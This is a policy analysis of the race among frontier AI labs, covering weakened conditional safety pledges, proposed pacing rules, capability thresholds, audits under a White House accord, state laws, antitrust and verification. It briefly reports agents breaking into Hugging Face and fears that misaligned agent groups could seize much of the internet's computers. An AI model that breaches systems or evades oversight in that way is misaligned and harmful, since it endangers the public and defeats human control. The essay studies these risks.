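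The requirement to stay more protective than the rival could still allow a large drop in protection. If a rival's filters block 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the requirement with filters that block 51%, even if it had planned to block 95%.

During a race, a lab gives up the most by keeping a promise to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development at a "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches one such threshold if it produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. A lab that halted there would give up the research feedback loop just as it became most valuable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

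Google DeepMind put a similar condition into the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections benefit society much less if only one lab has them.

Anthropic started from a stricter position. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

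Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it said "has not yet arisen".

In Gan's model, one lab stopping alone still cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But the model assumes that all labs are equally careful. If the lab that stops is the one doing the best safety research, the benefit could be much smaller.

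### What Anthropic would do if everyone did

Outsiders can rarely tell what a lab would do without rivals. Anthropic's policy gives better evidence of this than any of the compute figures, because it lists the company's own plans for each dangerous level of AI capability beside the standards the company thinks the whole industry should meet.

At the lower levels, the two lists nearly match. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself but does not guarantee that it will.

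What Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it promises to do itself differ most for models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a model should make a strong case that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research into security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports. It will try to reach the level of security it recommends for everyone, but it doesn't promise to stop development until it does.

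That difference roughly shows which safety work Anthropic won't guarantee unless its rivals take matching action. It probably overstates the role of competition, because Anthropic can recommend a standard without spending anything and might find this one too expensive to meet even if it had no competitors.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic also commits to stay in line with industry standards where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of conditional restraint lets firms slow down together, because each expects the other to do so.

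Conditional promises work badly in a large group. Suppose four of five labs each promise to be careful as long as every other lab is. If the fifth ignores safety, none of the four has to keep its promise, although most of the industry wanted to be careful. Conditional promises also depend on what each lab believes about the others. A lab that wrongly suspects a rival of cutting its safety tests may relax its own, and the rival may then do the same in response.

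### From asking for brakes to asking to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a way to slow AI development if it became necessary. Anthropic said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to take part, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. OpenAI's leaders proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

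The staff letter of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

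Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

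He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
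3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first step. A lab with embedded evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time, but it doesn't have to slow down.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Days later he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

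In June, Scientific American quoted a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk later replied to Amodei, "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release, as with Claude Mythos, need not slow the research feedback loop.

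### Two proposals on November 30

Amodei's second essay outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives the details of the speed limit. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

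If a model would double researchers' speed, waiting 90 days to use it sets them back 45 days, compared with 7 days under the 14-day rule. A 90-day wait would also limit a lab to using about four generations of models a year to develop their successors, however quickly the models could do that work. The lab could still try to make each generation a bigger improvement, or argue that an improved model wasn't really new.

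Even so, the wait alone would probably not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Four generations that each doubled research speed would give safety researchers only about six extra months. The rest would have to come from his fifth element.

OpenAI proposed limits on capability instead. Labs would agree on a series of thresholds, and each lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing the next one. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

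OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The other tests would be essential, because training on hacking tasks can make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

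The two proposals would affect a leading lab differently. If every lab has to wait 90 days, a lab that is two months ahead stays two months ahead. A threshold stops the leader while its rivals catch up, unless the leader is also first to prove that its safeguards work. Under OpenAI's scheme, safety work could therefore become a way to win. If someone independent judged the proof, that would be a big improvement on a race in which safety work only slows a lab down.

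People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's publication of its own perplexity results as a step it had taken despite their competitive sensitivity. The table shows which steps each company was willing to take by itself:

| Company | Alone | Only with others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, 14-day wait, postponed training run | Limits on the industry's pace, including the 60–90-day wait |
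| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, pauses when it thinks them necessary, published perplexity results | Capability thresholds that bind every lab |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific in Hassabis's reported reply | Support for pacing |
| xAI | Nothing specific in Musk's reported replies | Support for pacing, with research continuing |

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If one of the three leading labs does not slow down, the other two will find it harder to justify further delays to their investors.

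### Audits without a speed limit

On September 29, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the signatories' companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to put four layers of protection in place:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use
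- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

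Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves each lab free to decide how much compute goes to capability research. A month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize as much as before, so labs have the same reason to hurry. Making the four layers compulsory by law wouldn't change that incentive.

Better safety research could even speed the race up. In Gan's model, if safety research became 1.5 times as productive and labs kept to the same pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. But labs would respond to the lower danger by putting 78% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, which would cancel about a third of the reduction and leave the risk at 59%.

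Gan's argument follows almost directly from his assumption that audits never cause delays, but a real audit might. OpenAI's new safety reviews already slow its releases, and an outside auditor who found a serious fault could do the same if the company had to fix it before continuing. The accord requires companies to fix problems but doesn't require them to hold a model back until they do. If it did, audits could slow careless labs down.

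Audits could also help labs trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to slow down together when each can quickly see what the other is doing. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a lab may learn nothing from its rivals' audits.

### What the remedies would change

A remedy can make second place more valuable, make labs bear more of the harm they cause, let labs see what their rivals are doing, or directly limit the speed of development. Most remedies that are already law are of the third kind.

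| Remedy | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Prize gap | Proposed |
| Liability for careless harm | A lab's share of the harm | Existing law |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | A lab's share of the harm | Proposed |
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Knowledge of rivals | Law in California; New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027 |
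| Independent audits | Knowledge of rivals, if published | Voluntary under the accord; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Knowledge of rivals, if they can report | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI; proposed as law |
| 14-day wait | Speed | Voluntary at Anthropic |
| 60–90-day wait | Speed | Proposed |
| Capability thresholds | Speed, and possibly the prize gap | Proposed |

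Sharing the gains gets the least attention, although in many of the models labs rush because the winner gets much more than the others. OpenAI's November proposal expressed a belief in a market where "many companies can succeed" instead of one winner, but that aim doesn't provide a way to share profits. A lab worth more than a trillion dollars would struggle to justify to shareholders a promise to give part of its winnings to competitors or charity.

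Liability already exists, and Amodei wants to keep it. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a new safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Another weakness of liability is that it can depend on how rivals behave, because courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other companies in the industry do. If every lab cut its testing time, a short test might start to look reasonable.

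The state laws grew partly out of the labs' own frameworks, according to GovAI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the laws. Since January 2026, California has required published frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. New York's law will cover large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

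None of these requirements limits how fast a lab can develop models. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. The laws may still matter because they force labs to put their plans in writing, so journalists, investors and rivals can see when a lab weakens its plans. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

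### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier labs favour companies that can afford "armies of lawyers". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this worry to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under.

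The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Suppose evaluators and legal staff cost every lab $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A high revenue threshold, like New York's, exempts the start-up. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly affects the leaders and might give newcomers time to catch up.

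Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. This concern is reasonable given the events of 2026, when, as Nolan describes, the US government spent two months restricting some frontier models and releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. A fixed waiting period for everyone would leave officials less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval, although letting them extend the wait would restore some of that room.

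### Could labs legally agree to slow down?

Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver in September. Even the accord's regular meetings about standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements on research pace and safety from agreements on prices or output. He points out that the US Department of Justice already judges some joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But his model has no prices or customers, so he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

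A judge would have good reason to be suspicious of an agreement between labs to slow down, because the common rule in Gan's model is the one that maximises their joint profits. The labs profit from going slower because they avoid a catastrophe, but a cartel could use the same argument to disguise an agreement that only spared its members the cost of competing. If Congress or an agency set the limit, the labs wouldn't have to negotiate it among themselves.

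### What if China doesn't slow down?

Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can protect its lead with tighter controls on chips, distillation and theft.

That answer has limits, even by his own figures. He puts American labs no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, yet hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment. The lead alone can't provide that much time. Chinese labs would also slow down somewhat if they had fewer new American models to learn from, and chip controls might slow them further, but nobody knows by how much.

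The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead over China. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That is a fair criticism of chip controls as a way to make China careful, but they could still make it easier for the United States to be cautious. Sharing evidence about accidents might do more to persuade China, and Amodei welcomes a planned hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in his November essay.

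Foreign competition is also a weak reason for American labs to reject a shared delay. If every American lab waited 90 days, their order would stay the same, and they would lose only part of their lead over China.

### Can anyone check?

A speed limit on AI research does not work if labs can break it in secret. Gan notes that even when every lab is complying, any one of them could improve its odds of winning with a secret burst of research.

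The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Later US–Soviet agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Outsiders can't monitor AI self-improvement this way, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that labs might find ways around limits on computing power and other inputs.

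Embedded evaluators are the best way so far to verify such pledges, at least within the United States. Someone with an employee's access can look up which model ran which job and when, as checking a waiting period requires. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They need to be free to report what they find, and someone other than the lab should decide whether to replace them, because an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to accuse it of cheating.

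An agreement with China would require each side to allow inspectors, or equipment that both sides trusted, inside its most secret data centres. Amodei's September plan has four levels of agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. The third is a speed limit, and neither country can yet check whether the other is keeping to one.
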